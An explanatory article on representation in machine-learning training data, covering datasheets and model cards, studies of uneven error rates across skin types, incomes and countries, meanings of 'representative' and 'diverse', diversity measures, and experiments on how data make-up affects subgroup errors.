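# Diverse Training Data and Dataset Documentation: Representation, Datasheets and Model Cards

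## Where the calls for diverse data and documentation came from

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data. Since about 2018, researchers and policymakers have urged developers to collect data from more kinds of people, places and languages, and to publish a structured description of it. The best-known descriptions are the datasheet, in which a dataset's makers answer set questions about it, and the model card, a short document that developers publish with a trained model. Much of the impetus came from a few studies of image-recognition systems, published between 2017 and 2019, which found that the systems made far more mistakes on images of some groups of people and some parts of the world than on others.

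### Learning from examples

A machine-learning model is a program whose rules nobody wrote by hand. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure, in which a developer starts with a question, gathers a dataset of past answers, and trains a model to give responses that agree with them. For a system that names objects in photographs, the past answers are photographs with labels such as "bridegroom" or "soap". A training program compares the model's prediction with the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The examples used for this are the training data. Developers then score the model on other examples, called the evaluation data. A benchmark is an evaluation set that many teams share so that they can compare results.

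The make-up of the training data affects how a system works once people use it, as *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) points out, while the make-up of the evaluation data limits what anyone can measure about it. If every bridegroom in the training photographs wears a dark suit, a model can do well by picking up on suits, and it will get an excellent score if the evaluation photographs come from the same source. Nobody will find the problem until the model is tested on weddings where bridegrooms dress differently, such as in Hyderabad.

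A model's average score can hide poor performance on a small subgroup (a part of the population or data picked out by some trait). The overall error rate is the average of the subgroups' error rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the evaluation data. If a model has a 2% error rate on 950 test faces from one group and a 30% error rate on 50 from another, it gets 34 of the 1,000 faces wrong, and its developer can truthfully advertise 96.6% accuracy. The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting the score separately for each subgroup.

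### Why the same data keeps coming back

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) observed in *No Classification without Representation* that large datasets are expensive, so developers rely on a small number of free ones. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured this concentration using a catalogue of machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2020. They used the Gini coefficient, which here would be 0 if researchers on a task used all its datasets equally and 1 if they all used a single one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60, and concentration had risen over the period, though less in language processing. In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets made for a different task.

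Researchers have good reasons to reuse existing datasets. A shared benchmark lets them compare methods, and a high score on a well-known one helps get a paper published, whereas building a dataset earns little credit. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes another reason, the legal scholar Levendowski's argument that copyright pushes developers toward data unlikely to get them sued. One such source is the archive of 1.6 million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, most of whose senders were male senior managers.

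*OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open datasets for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training, still rework existing ones. The two most reused mathematics datasets listed in *Tracing the Roots* (2026) both date from 2021. A gap in one team's dataset can therefore carry over into many other teams' work.

### The studies that started the calls

Shankar and colleagues at Google studied where the pictures in two popular free collections, ImageNet and Open Images, came from. ImageNet first appeared in 2009, and its 2012 version has about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Open Images, from 2016, lists about 9 million. The team used clues such as accompanying text and web-address data to infer the country for roughly 2 million of the Open Images pictures. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and six countries in North America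 and Europe supplied 60%. China supplied 1% and India 2%. Among the smaller share of ImageNet pictures that the team could place, around 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

They then tested two published models, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images. Workers in Hyderabad searched the web for pictures that matched given labels and came from a community they identified with. The ImageNet model was likely to label the bridegrooms in these pictures as chain mail. In a second test, with pictures sorted by country, the Open Images model recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

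Shankar and colleagues could examine both the training pictures and the failures of models trained on them, which most later studies could not do. They did not retrain a model with more Indian weddings to see whether the errors went away, so the link between gaps in the data and the models' failures is a correlation. They also collected their test pictures through web search and image classifiers, which may have screened out some of the hardest cases. They attributed the trouble to other people using the collections for purposes their creators had not built them for.

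Newer and much larger collections are skewed in the same way. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find place names in English captions for images of 20 everyday things, such as houses and flags, from three web-scale collections. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could locate, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with its economic output (0.82). The shares also varied with the language of the captions. Among Spanish captions in one of the collections, South America's share was 26.4%.

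In the most often cited study, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The services label a face as male or female, which is a different task from identifying the person. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked the skin types in two existing benchmarks using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification that dermatologists use, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the US government's IJB-A benchmark and 86.2% of Adience. So they built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries where women hold a large share of seats. In the new set, 46.4% of the people had darker skin and 44.6% were women.

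They ran the portraits through the services in April and May 2017, with these error rates, in per cent:

| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A customer who saw only the first column would not know that one service was nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. The choice of benchmark matters just as much. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the new set but only 4.4% of IJB-A. With the same subgroup error rates on a set with IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

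Many of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, which could have skewed the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and sharp and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's service misclassifying 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else.

Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the training data, and none of the companies' documentation mentioned it. *Gender Shades* is strong evidence that the products failed more often for some groups than for others, and that the benchmarks of the day were badly suited to detecting this. Skewed training data is a plausible cause, but the study did not test whether it was responsible. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might be a proxy for facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training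 data, and they noted that default camera settings favour lighter skin. Yet by May 2018, Holland and colleagues were already stating as fact that non-representative data caused skin-shade bias in facial recognition.

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested systems on household goods rather than faces. The Facebook team used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. They showed 20,455 pictures in 117 categories to five commercial cloud services and one model trained on public data. Each system could offer five guesses, and human raters judged whether any was right. For soap in a Nepalese home, Microsoft's guesses were food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes on less than $50 a month than for homes on more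 than $3,500. It was at least 15 percentage points lower for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for pictures from the United States.

Poor homes are concentrated in certain countries, so DeVries and colleagues repeated the test on 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so differences between countries cannot fully explain the pattern. They suggested two causes. ImageNet and two similar collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and dataset builders usually find pictures by searching for English words. Searching Flickr for "wedding" in Hindi returns visibly different scenes from the same search in English. Both causes are reasonable, but the team did not test either with an experiment and had not examined the data used to train the five cloud services.

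Some of the income gap may also come from the test's labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels things by their function, so pots and pans for keeping food cool count as "refrigerators", and a system that answers "pot" could be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes a relabelling that records both the object and its use, for instance that a picture filed under "bed" shows a straw mat that people sleep on. But labels don't explain the whole gap, and better models shouldn't be expected to close it on their own. *STAMP* (2026) reports that, on a 1,600-picture version of Dollar Street, stronger image models bring larger accuracy gains for richer homes than for poorer ones.

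### Collect differently, and write it down

One response was to change what goes into the data. Shankar and colleagues wanted new datasets to be designed for broad geographic coverage from the start. DeVries and colleagues suggested resampling image collections by geography and training models in several languages, but warned that this might not be enough without algorithms that can learn a new category from a few examples.

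The other response was documentation. *Gender Shades* illustrated the need for it, because the researchers had looked for the training data and could not find it. The paper asked companies to disclose the demographic make-up of both training data and benchmarks, along with accuracy by subgroup. Such disclosure was far from ordinary practice. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two language-processing conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English. In a survey of data specialists by Holland and colleagues, 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) quotes one data scientist's policy as "if it is available to us, we ingest it".

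The documentation proposals came within about a year of one another:

- **March 2018.** Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a statement of its characteristics and recommended uses. They posted their first draft on 23 March 2018. Timnit Gebru was also the co-author of *Gender Shades*.
- **May 2018.** Holland and colleagues proposed a nutrition label for datasets, which uses software to generate some of its contents, such as summary statistics.
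- **August 2018.** Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, a group at IBM, proposed that suppliers of AI services declare their purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance.
- **December 2018.** Bender and Friedman published data statements for language data, which describe the speakers and the people who labelled their words.
- **January 2019.** Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented one- to two-page records for trained models at a conference in Atlanta, with results by subgroup at their centre.

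By January 2020, Gebru and colleagues could report that Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets internally.

### The hoped-for chain

All of these documents inform people choosing a dataset, a model or a service, but in several of the proposals, documentation was also meant to improve the data itself. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read every question before collecting any data, so that they would reflect on their plans and have the chance to change them. They opposed automating the process for this reason. Holland and colleagues expected outside pressure to have a similar effect, because a label would create an "expectation of explanation" and creators who expected to explain themselves would collect data more carefully.

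Bender and Friedman described how documentation could lead to more diverse data across a whole field. In a scenario they set in 2022, data statements have become routine, and funding bodies compare them with surveys of the world's languages to identify neglected populations, which leads to funding for new datasets. They acknowledged that nobody could test such effects in advance. They also imagined the opposite outcome, in which strict documentation rules lead researchers to make fewer new datasets because it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement.

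Gebru and colleagues also cautioned that datasheets do not completely solve bias. Creators cannot foresee every use of their data, and often lack the demographic information that would reveal a skew. The two example datasheets in the paper describe a collection of faces from 2007 and a set of film reviews from 2004, both finished long before anyone asked the questions in a datasheet. People can still use a datasheet for an old dataset to decide against it or choose another, but it is too late to change how the data was collected.

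## What "diverse" and "representative" data mean

Dataset creators who plan before collecting still have to decide what mix of data to aim for, and the early studies chose different mixes. Shankar and colleagues wanted broad geographic coverage, while Buolamwini and Gebru sought a nearly even split by sex and skin type. People use "diverse" and "representative" for both, but a dataset can meet one of these aims while falling far short of the other.

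### Five targets for the same thousand records

Suppose a hospital wants 1,000 patient records from a population with five ethnic groups. The smallest group is 2% of the population and the other four are 24.5% each. The number of records that should come from the smallest group depends on the target.

A proportional sample, in which each group has the same share as in the population, has 20. If the hospital draws patients at random, the number will usually be between about 11 and 29, but the hospital can fix it at 20 by sampling each group separately, which is called stratified sampling. Averages in a proportional sample, such as average blood pressure, are good estimates of the population's averages.

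An equal sample has 200 records from each group, which makes comparisons with the smallest group much more reliable. But to estimate anything about the whole population, the hospital must count each record from that group as a tenth of a record, and each of the others as about 1.2. This weighting makes the estimates from the 1,000 records only about as precise as those from a proportional sample of 830, by a standard formula that *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) applies to surveys. The paper also describes a compromise in which each group's share of the sample is proportional to the square root of its share of the population, which would give the smallest group 67 records.

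The hospital may instead want enough records from each group to reach a set accuracy. To measure a model's error rate in each group to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about 385 test records per group if it expects the rate to be around 10%, whatever the group's size. Twenty records would leave a margin of roughly 13 points, and 200 a margin of about 4. A thousand records are therefore too few for five groups, and a proportional sample would need more than 19,000 to include 385 from the smallest. Developers can't use a similar formula to calculate how many training records a model needs to get 90% of a group's cases right, so they have to find out by training on larger and larger samples.

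Coverage means that every relevant kind of case appears in the data, in whatever proportion. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) describes a strict version in which the sample needs at least one observation from each relevant part of the population, so a single record from the smallest group would be enough. The relevant parts can also be conditions, such as the clinic or scanner, and 200 records from one clinic with one scanner would leave most of those out. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which follows objectives anticipated by the European aviation regulator, treats data as representative if it follows a prescribed distribution of operating conditions, and separately checks that the test data covers the whole range of those conditions.

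Variety of viewpoints concerns the annotators who label the records, not the patients. Suppose three annotators rate how much pain each patient's notes describe, and the majority rating becomes the label. If the hospital recruits annotators at random from the same population, people from the smallest group will form the majority on only about one record in the thousand. A proportional pool of annotators can therefore leave a small group with almost no influence on the labels. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) point out in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* that majority voting can exclude minority views even on tasks that seem objective, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

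### What people have meant by "representative"

Statisticians argued about the word "representative" long before machine learning. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the formal debate to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiær proposed that governments could study part of a population instead of counting all of it. Some colleagues thought this was dangerous. Kiær promised an "approximate miniature" of the population, like a small barrel holding the same mixture as a very large one. He argued that if samples taken from both barrels in every direction matched, one could learn about the large barrel by studying the small one.

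Chasalow and Levy use the term "universal representativeness" for the hope behind this analogy, a proportional match on every variable at once. Such a match would be very convenient for machine learning because anyone could reuse a dataset for any purpose. But it is impossible, because nobody can check every variable and the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables.

In 1934 Jerzy Neyman avoided the problem by applying the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. Under his approach, the researcher must know each person's chance of selection and be able to correct for it, but the sample can be lopsided. The hospital's equal sample would meet this requirement, but a collection of pictures from the web generally would not, since nobody knows how likely any given picture was to be included. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*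 (2021) makes the related point that it is impossible to demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown.

By 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller could list six uses of "representative sample". In Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's summary, the phrase could mean:

- a miniature of the population;
- a sample that no selective force had shaped;
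- a typical or ideal case;
- coverage of the population's variety;
- a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer specifies later;
- praise for the data, with no argument behind it.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found all six senses still in use across 140 papers that introduced datasets at two machine-learning conferences in 2021. The coverage sense appeared in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other, and the miniature sense in 14% and 31%. Fewer than a tenth of the papers simply asserted that their data were representative, but one of these described questions drawn from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suspected that datasheets had encouraged the coverage sense, because the template's question about representativeness uses geographic coverage as its example.

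They also tested how this choice affects predictions, using US census data on 195,665 working Californians. They trained simple models to predict income from samples of 31,306 people. One kind of sample was proportional, and another favoured people with unusual combinations of traits to increase coverage. Models trained on proportional samples made better predictions for other Californians, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83. But models trained for coverage did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico). They also had smaller gaps on two fairness measures between white people and Native Americans, who were 0.9% of the Californian data. Those measures test whether predictions depend on a person's group, so smaller gaps do not show that income predictions for Native Americans were more accurate.

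Representative data is data whose make-up matches a stated target, such as the population a system will serve. Diverse data covers many kinds of people, places, languages or conditions, whether or not in proportion to their numbers. If a hospital samples equal numbers of patients from groups of different sizes, the sample is diverse, but it does not represent the hospital's population unless someone reweights it. The term "representative" therefore means little until someone names the target, including in laws such as the EU's AI Act, which asks for "sufficiently representative" data.

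### Crossing traits empties the cells

*Gender Shades* found its highest error rates among darker-skinned women, a group defined by two traits. Each trait added to a combination like this leaves far fewer examples in each group. The table shows the size of the hospital's smallest group as the hospital divides it further by sex, region and age, assuming that these traits are spread evenly and independently.

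| Patients | Expected in a random sample of 1,000 | Chance of having none | Expected in an equal sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group | 20 | almost zero | 200 |
| Also of one sex | 10 | under 0.01% | 100 |
| Also from one of five regions | 2 | 14% | 20 |
| Also in one of four age bands | 0.5 | 61% | 5 |

If the second trait is rare too, two traits can be enough to leave a cell empty. With a disability that affects 5% of people, the random sample would contain an average of one disabled patient from the smallest group, and a 37% chance remains that it would contain none. Reweighting cannot fix an empty cell because there are no records to give more weight to.

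Balancing every cell does not help much either. The five groups, two sexes, five regions and four age bands make 200 cells, so each would get five records, far too few to measure an error rate. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2020 project to balance the demographics of ImageNet. Its developers could balance only one attribute at a time, because combining race and gender, for example, left some categories with too few pictures.

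Hadfield and Konya divided the world's population by country, gender and age into 2,699 cells. They scored how closely a survey sample matched that population on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. In simulations, even the best possible choice of 1,000 respondents scored about 0.79. Seven rounds of a real survey, with about 1,000 people each, averaged 0.99 on gender alone but 0.34 on country, gender and age combined. Survey organizers can therefore truthfully report a near-perfect gender balance even when their sample is far from representative of the world's population.

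### What the measures miss

The simplest measures start from labelled traits and compare shares. Hadfield and Konya's index takes the gap between each group's share of the sample (p) and of the population (q), adds the gaps up, and subtracts half the total from 1:

1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

The hospital's equal sample scores 0.82, but a sample that left out the smallest group and split the records evenly among the other four would score 0.98. An index of this kind measures how closely the sample matches the population overall, so leaving out 2% of people barely affects it. For this reason, Hadfield and Konya report a separate coverage score, which is the share of sizeable cells that contain at least one person.

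Entropy measures variety without reference to a population. With s as each group's share of the sample, it is −Σ s ln s, and raising *e* to that power gives an effective number of groups. The equal sample has 5, the proportional sample about 4.3, and the sample without the smallest group 4. These results would be the same whichever group was the small one. Nguyen and Ploeger borrow from ecology the concepts of richness (how many kinds there are), evenness (how balanced they are) and disparity (how different they are from one another). Entropy combines richness and evenness but leaves out disparity. A bigger dataset is not necessarily more diverse, because adding data cannot reduce richness but can easily reduce evenness.

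All such counts depend on the labels. For photographs of people, researchers often label apparent skin tone. The six-point Fitzpatrick scale that Buolamwini and Gebru used was designed to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. In 2022, Google released a ten-shade alternative that the sociologist Ellis Monk designed to represent a broader range of skin tones. With either scale, an annotator working from a photograph can mistake the effects of lighting for skin tone. Both scales measure only colour, so people from southern India and West Africa can get the same rating.

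Labels for race and gender are more contentious, particularly when an annotator or a program infers them from a face or a name. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) summarise the objections in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*. Two gender categories exclude anyone who fits neither, and racial categories can make social groupings look natural. Racial categories also change, as those in the US census have done repeatedly. Paullada and colleagues add that creators of face datasets often failed to explain how annotators had assigned race and gender.

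Using a program to infer group membership also introduces statistical errors, which are worst for small groups. Suppose a program correctly recognises 95% of the members of the hospital's smallest group and wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to it. In the proportional sample, it would find 19 of the 20 members and add 49 other patients, so nearly three-quarters of the patients it assigned to the group would not belong to it. Asking people directly avoids this problem, but dataset creators can rarely do so for pictures gathered from the web. Without any labels, nobody can report results by subgroup.

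Shares by country or language are easier to collect, but they hide variation within each country or language. DeVries and colleagues found that accuracy rose with income within India. Nguyen and Ploeger note that datasets tend to favour the standard variety of a language, so a dataset with a large share of English may include little dialect. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the Broad Twitter Corpus, a collection of English posts from six countries. Its creators left out other countries, such as Botswana and Singapore, because they could not find enough local workers.

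Other diversity measures do not need human labels. A trained model turns each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items, and a formula scores how spread out the embeddings are. The Vendi Score, a well-known example, applies entropy to a table of similarities between items, so 1,000 identical pictures score 1 and 1,000 pictures with nothing in common score 1,000.

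The result depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, computed Vendi Scores for altered versions of a set of handwritten digits. When they compared raw pixels, thin digits scored 38.2 and thick digits 13.9. When they compared edge directions, thick digits scored slightly higher, at 10.2 against 9.7. Nguyen and Ploeger add that such scores don't show what is missing from a dataset, which is what its creator most needs to know. *PLDiv* (2026), which presents another such score, includes an explicit warning that the score does not measure demographic representation.

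### Claiming diversity and measuring it

Zhao and colleagues studied what dataset creators meant by "diverse". They reviewed 135 image and text datasets, published up to September 2022, whose creators presented them as more diverse or less biased. Most often, in 58 datasets, the word meant variety in content, such as objects, poses or vocabulary. In another 26 it meant variety in where the data came from, in 18 variety in subject area, and in 16 variety in the people depicted or described. In only two did it mean variety among annotators. Even creators who meant the same thing measured it differently. For example, one dataset with "diverse" weather had nine kinds of weather and another had three.

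Zhao and colleagues recorded whether each dataset's paper gave a concrete definition of diversity, meaning a consistent one that listed what was more diverse, but they don't report how many did. They report that 52.9% justified the need for diverse data, which is an easier standard to meet. About three-quarters of the datasets came without any discussion of the collection method's drawbacks. The creators of 48.5% of the datasets evaluated them by training or testing a model on them. Zhao and colleagues consider this weak evidence of diversity, because a model's score can also rise when it relies on a shortcut in the data.

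Zhao and colleagues base their advice on measurement theory, which social scientists use for things they cannot observe directly, such as self-esteem. They recommend that dataset creators define the kind of diversity they want, choose indicators for it, and explain why their collection method suits it. Creators should then check the result, for instance by repeating part of the collection to see whether the mix is the same, or by comparing the dataset with existing ones. High agreement among annotators is usually a sign of quality, but Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on it when the aim is to capture different viewpoints.

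Zhao and colleagues tried the advice on SA-1B, a collection of 11 million images with unusually good documentation. SA-1B's creators had defined their indicators clearly, but they inferred each picture's country from its caption, where "Georgia" could be a country or a US state, and they did not disclose what instructions the photographers had received. Zhao and colleagues accept that this checking adds work for creators and may make very large datasets harder to build.

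Later work has mostly built on the paper. Nguyen and Ploeger agree that creators should measure diversity, but object that Zhao and colleagues concentrate on how to construct a dataset and say less about the measures themselves. They also worry that developers will fill their datasets with irrelevant text to get a high diversity score.

Sourget and colleagues tested whether the scores help in choosing training data. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung from chest X-rays, using the full training set, only patients of one sex, or only images from one of two scanners. Most of the image and metadata scores correlated only weakly (0.4 or less) with the models' performance. The exception compares a dataset with a chosen reference set, so it measures similarity to that set more than variety. These correlations are rough because there were only five training sets to rank. The team also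 interviewed a radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity in practice. Yet adding images from a second scanner to the training data led to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on incidental cues instead of signs of disease.

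## How the make-up of training data changes who a model fails

*Gender Shades* did not establish whether skewed training data caused the errors. A more direct test is to train several models that differ only in their training data and compare their errors. Researchers have done this with chest X-rays, captioned images from the web and other kinds of data. Adding examples from a poorly served subgroup often reduces its errors but sometimes makes no difference, and basic statistics helps explain when each happens.

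### Three sources of error

Suppose the hospital from the previous section trains a model on its proportional sample of 1,000 records, 20 of which come from the smallest group. Five of those patients have a certain symptom. In this group, 60% of people with the symptom have a serious illness, so the best rule is to predict illness for everyone in the group who has the symptom. That rule is wrong for 40% of them.

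A model that learns from five patients will often learn the wrong rule. In about 32% of possible samples, fewer than three of the five are ill, so the model learns to predict that such patients are healthy, which is wrong 60% of the time. Averaged over all possible samples, the error rate is about 46%. With 101 such patients, the model would learn the wrong rule in only about 2% of samples, and the average error rate would be 40.4%.

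More records of the same kind cannot reduce the error below 40%, because nothing in them distinguishes the ill patients from the healthy ones. The hospital would have to record something else, such as a blood test.

A different problem arises if the model is too simple to treat the groups differently. If the symptom is usually harmless in the four larger groups, a model that applies one rule to everyone will predict that patients with the symptom are healthy. It will be wrong about 60% of the smallest group's patients with the symptom, and adding more records in the same proportions won't change that.

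*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) uses the statistical names for these three problems. "Bias" here is a technical term and does not mean prejudice.

| Source of error | Meaning | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Predictions depend on which examples happened to be in the training data | More examples |
| Noise | Even the best possible prediction from the available information is sometimes wrong | More information about each person |
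| Bias | The model's typical prediction, across many possible training sets, differs from the best possible one | A more flexible model |

When a model predicts a number and its score is the squared error, a group's expected error is the sum of its noise (N), bias (B) and variance (V). The gap between groups 0 and 1 is therefore:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

The three differences can cancel out, so two groups with equal error rates may still have different problems. The formula for yes-or-no predictions has the same form, but it weights the noise and variance terms. Variance can lower the error when the typical prediction is wrong, because a model that predicts otherwise is then right.

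More data of the same kind reduces variance but leaves noise unchanged. It also leaves bias unchanged if the model is too simple, although Chen and colleagues note that for some flexible methods bias disappears as the data grows without limit.

One experiment in "Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" used a model to predict which of 32,561 people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this gap by 40%, but the trend suggested that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. The gap was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. One possible reason is that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which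 case more detailed job categories might help more than data on more people.

Another task was to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 70.8%. A group's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work for it. In a third dataset, of book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for books by women. Chen and colleagues estimated that sampling more of the less represented gender might close the gap completely.

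Inaccurate measurements can also make a model less accurate for one group than another, as *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows for a simple linear model. Suppose a model estimates patients' true blood pressure from an unreliable cuff. Because part of every reading is error, the best-fitting line pulls each estimate toward the overall average. If 90% of patients average 120 and a smaller group averages 150, the overall average is 123. A line that keeps 70% of each deviation from 123 will, on average, be about 1 point too high for the large group and 8 points too low for the small one. A better cuff would fix this, but more data from the same cuff would not.

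### How much each extra example helps

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's loss depends on the make-up of the training data. Loss is a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are, such as its error rate. For a group g:

loss ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

The symbols have these meanings:

- n_g is the number of training examples from group g.
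- n is the number of training examples from all groups together.
- σ_g² sets the size of the part of the loss that falls as the group's own examples increase.
- τ_g² sets the size of the part that falls as the total increases, whichever group the examples come from.
- p and q are positive numbers that set how quickly those two parts fall.
- δ_g is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data.

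The formula applies only once a group has a minimum number of examples. If the hospital trained a separate model for each group, τ_g would be zero, because no group would benefit from the others' records. If group membership made no difference to the prediction, and the model reflected this, σ_g would be zero and only the total number of examples would matter. Most cases fall in between. Chen and colleagues tried separate models in early tests and found that errors rose for both groups, since neither model could learn from the other group's examples.

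Suppose p is one half, so the first term is σ_g² divided by the square root of n_g. For a subgroup with 100 examples, that is σ_g²/10. Adding 300 examples brings the subgroup to 400 and halves the term to σ_g²/20. If the developer instead adds the 300 examples to a group that already has 10,000, that group's term falls only 1.5%, from σ_g²/100 to about σ_g²/101.5. The second term falls by the same percentage either way, because it depends only on the total number of examples.

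Expecting the term to halve when a group's examples quadruple is optimistic for most real data. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found exponents near one half in only one, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles (0.47 and 0.54). In the other four, which covered skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes, the exponents for a group's own examples ranged from about 0.02 to 0.21. Going from 100 to 400 examples reduces the term by 24% with an exponent of 0.2, and by less than 3% with an exponent of 0.02. These estimates are rough because quite different exponents can fit the same results.

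The formula also gives the mix that minimises the average loss over a whole population. If the groups differ only in size, each group's share of the data should be proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p at one half, the hospital's smallest group would get about 45 of the 1,000 records instead of 20. With p at 1, the result is the square-root compromise from the previous section. So even a hospital that cared only about average accuracy would have a reason to oversample small groups. The result depends on p being the same for every group, which it often wasn't in the fitted data.

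Developers rarely know these values in advance, so Rolf and colleagues estimated them from a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books. They then used the fitted formula to choose the mix that would minimise the loss for the worse-off genre in a larger dataset. Over ten trials, this mix was on average better for that genre than an equal or proportional mix, and it did not raise the overall loss. But the recommended share for one genre in a dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot, so 5,000 reviews were clearly too few to choose a mix reliably.

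### Men's and women's chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to recognise 14 chest diseases in 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the proportion of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, kept the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

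Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women than models trained only on women, and the same happened with the sexes reversed. When one sex made up a quarter of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. An even split worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone, even though it included only half as many images of that sex. This is expected under the allocation law, because the first examples from a group help more than later ones. The pattern also held for two other network designs and for a second dataset, CheXpert.

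Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, re-examined the same two collections. Some patients had more than 100 X-rays, so a few people could have strongly influenced the earlier results. Weng and colleagues used one image per patient and trained models on 0%, 50% or 100% women. In the NIH collection, all the models diagnosed a collapsed lung better in men, even those trained only on images of women. In CheXpert, the models diagnosed it better in women.

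Such gaps may arise because the task is harder for one group. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of breast tissue, whose shadow can hide part of the lungs from human radiologists too. But anatomy cannot easily explain a gap that reverses from one collection to another. Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image to remove the breasts, and the gap remained. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images. They concluded that something about the collections was responsible, perhaps wrong labels or differences in image quality, but they could not identify it. Balancing the sexes in the training data would not remove such a problem.

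### Skin cancer on dark skin

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a pooled analysis of skin-lesion systems, reports an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin than on lighter skin. It attributes the gap to unbalanced training data, but comparing finished systems cannot establish the cause.

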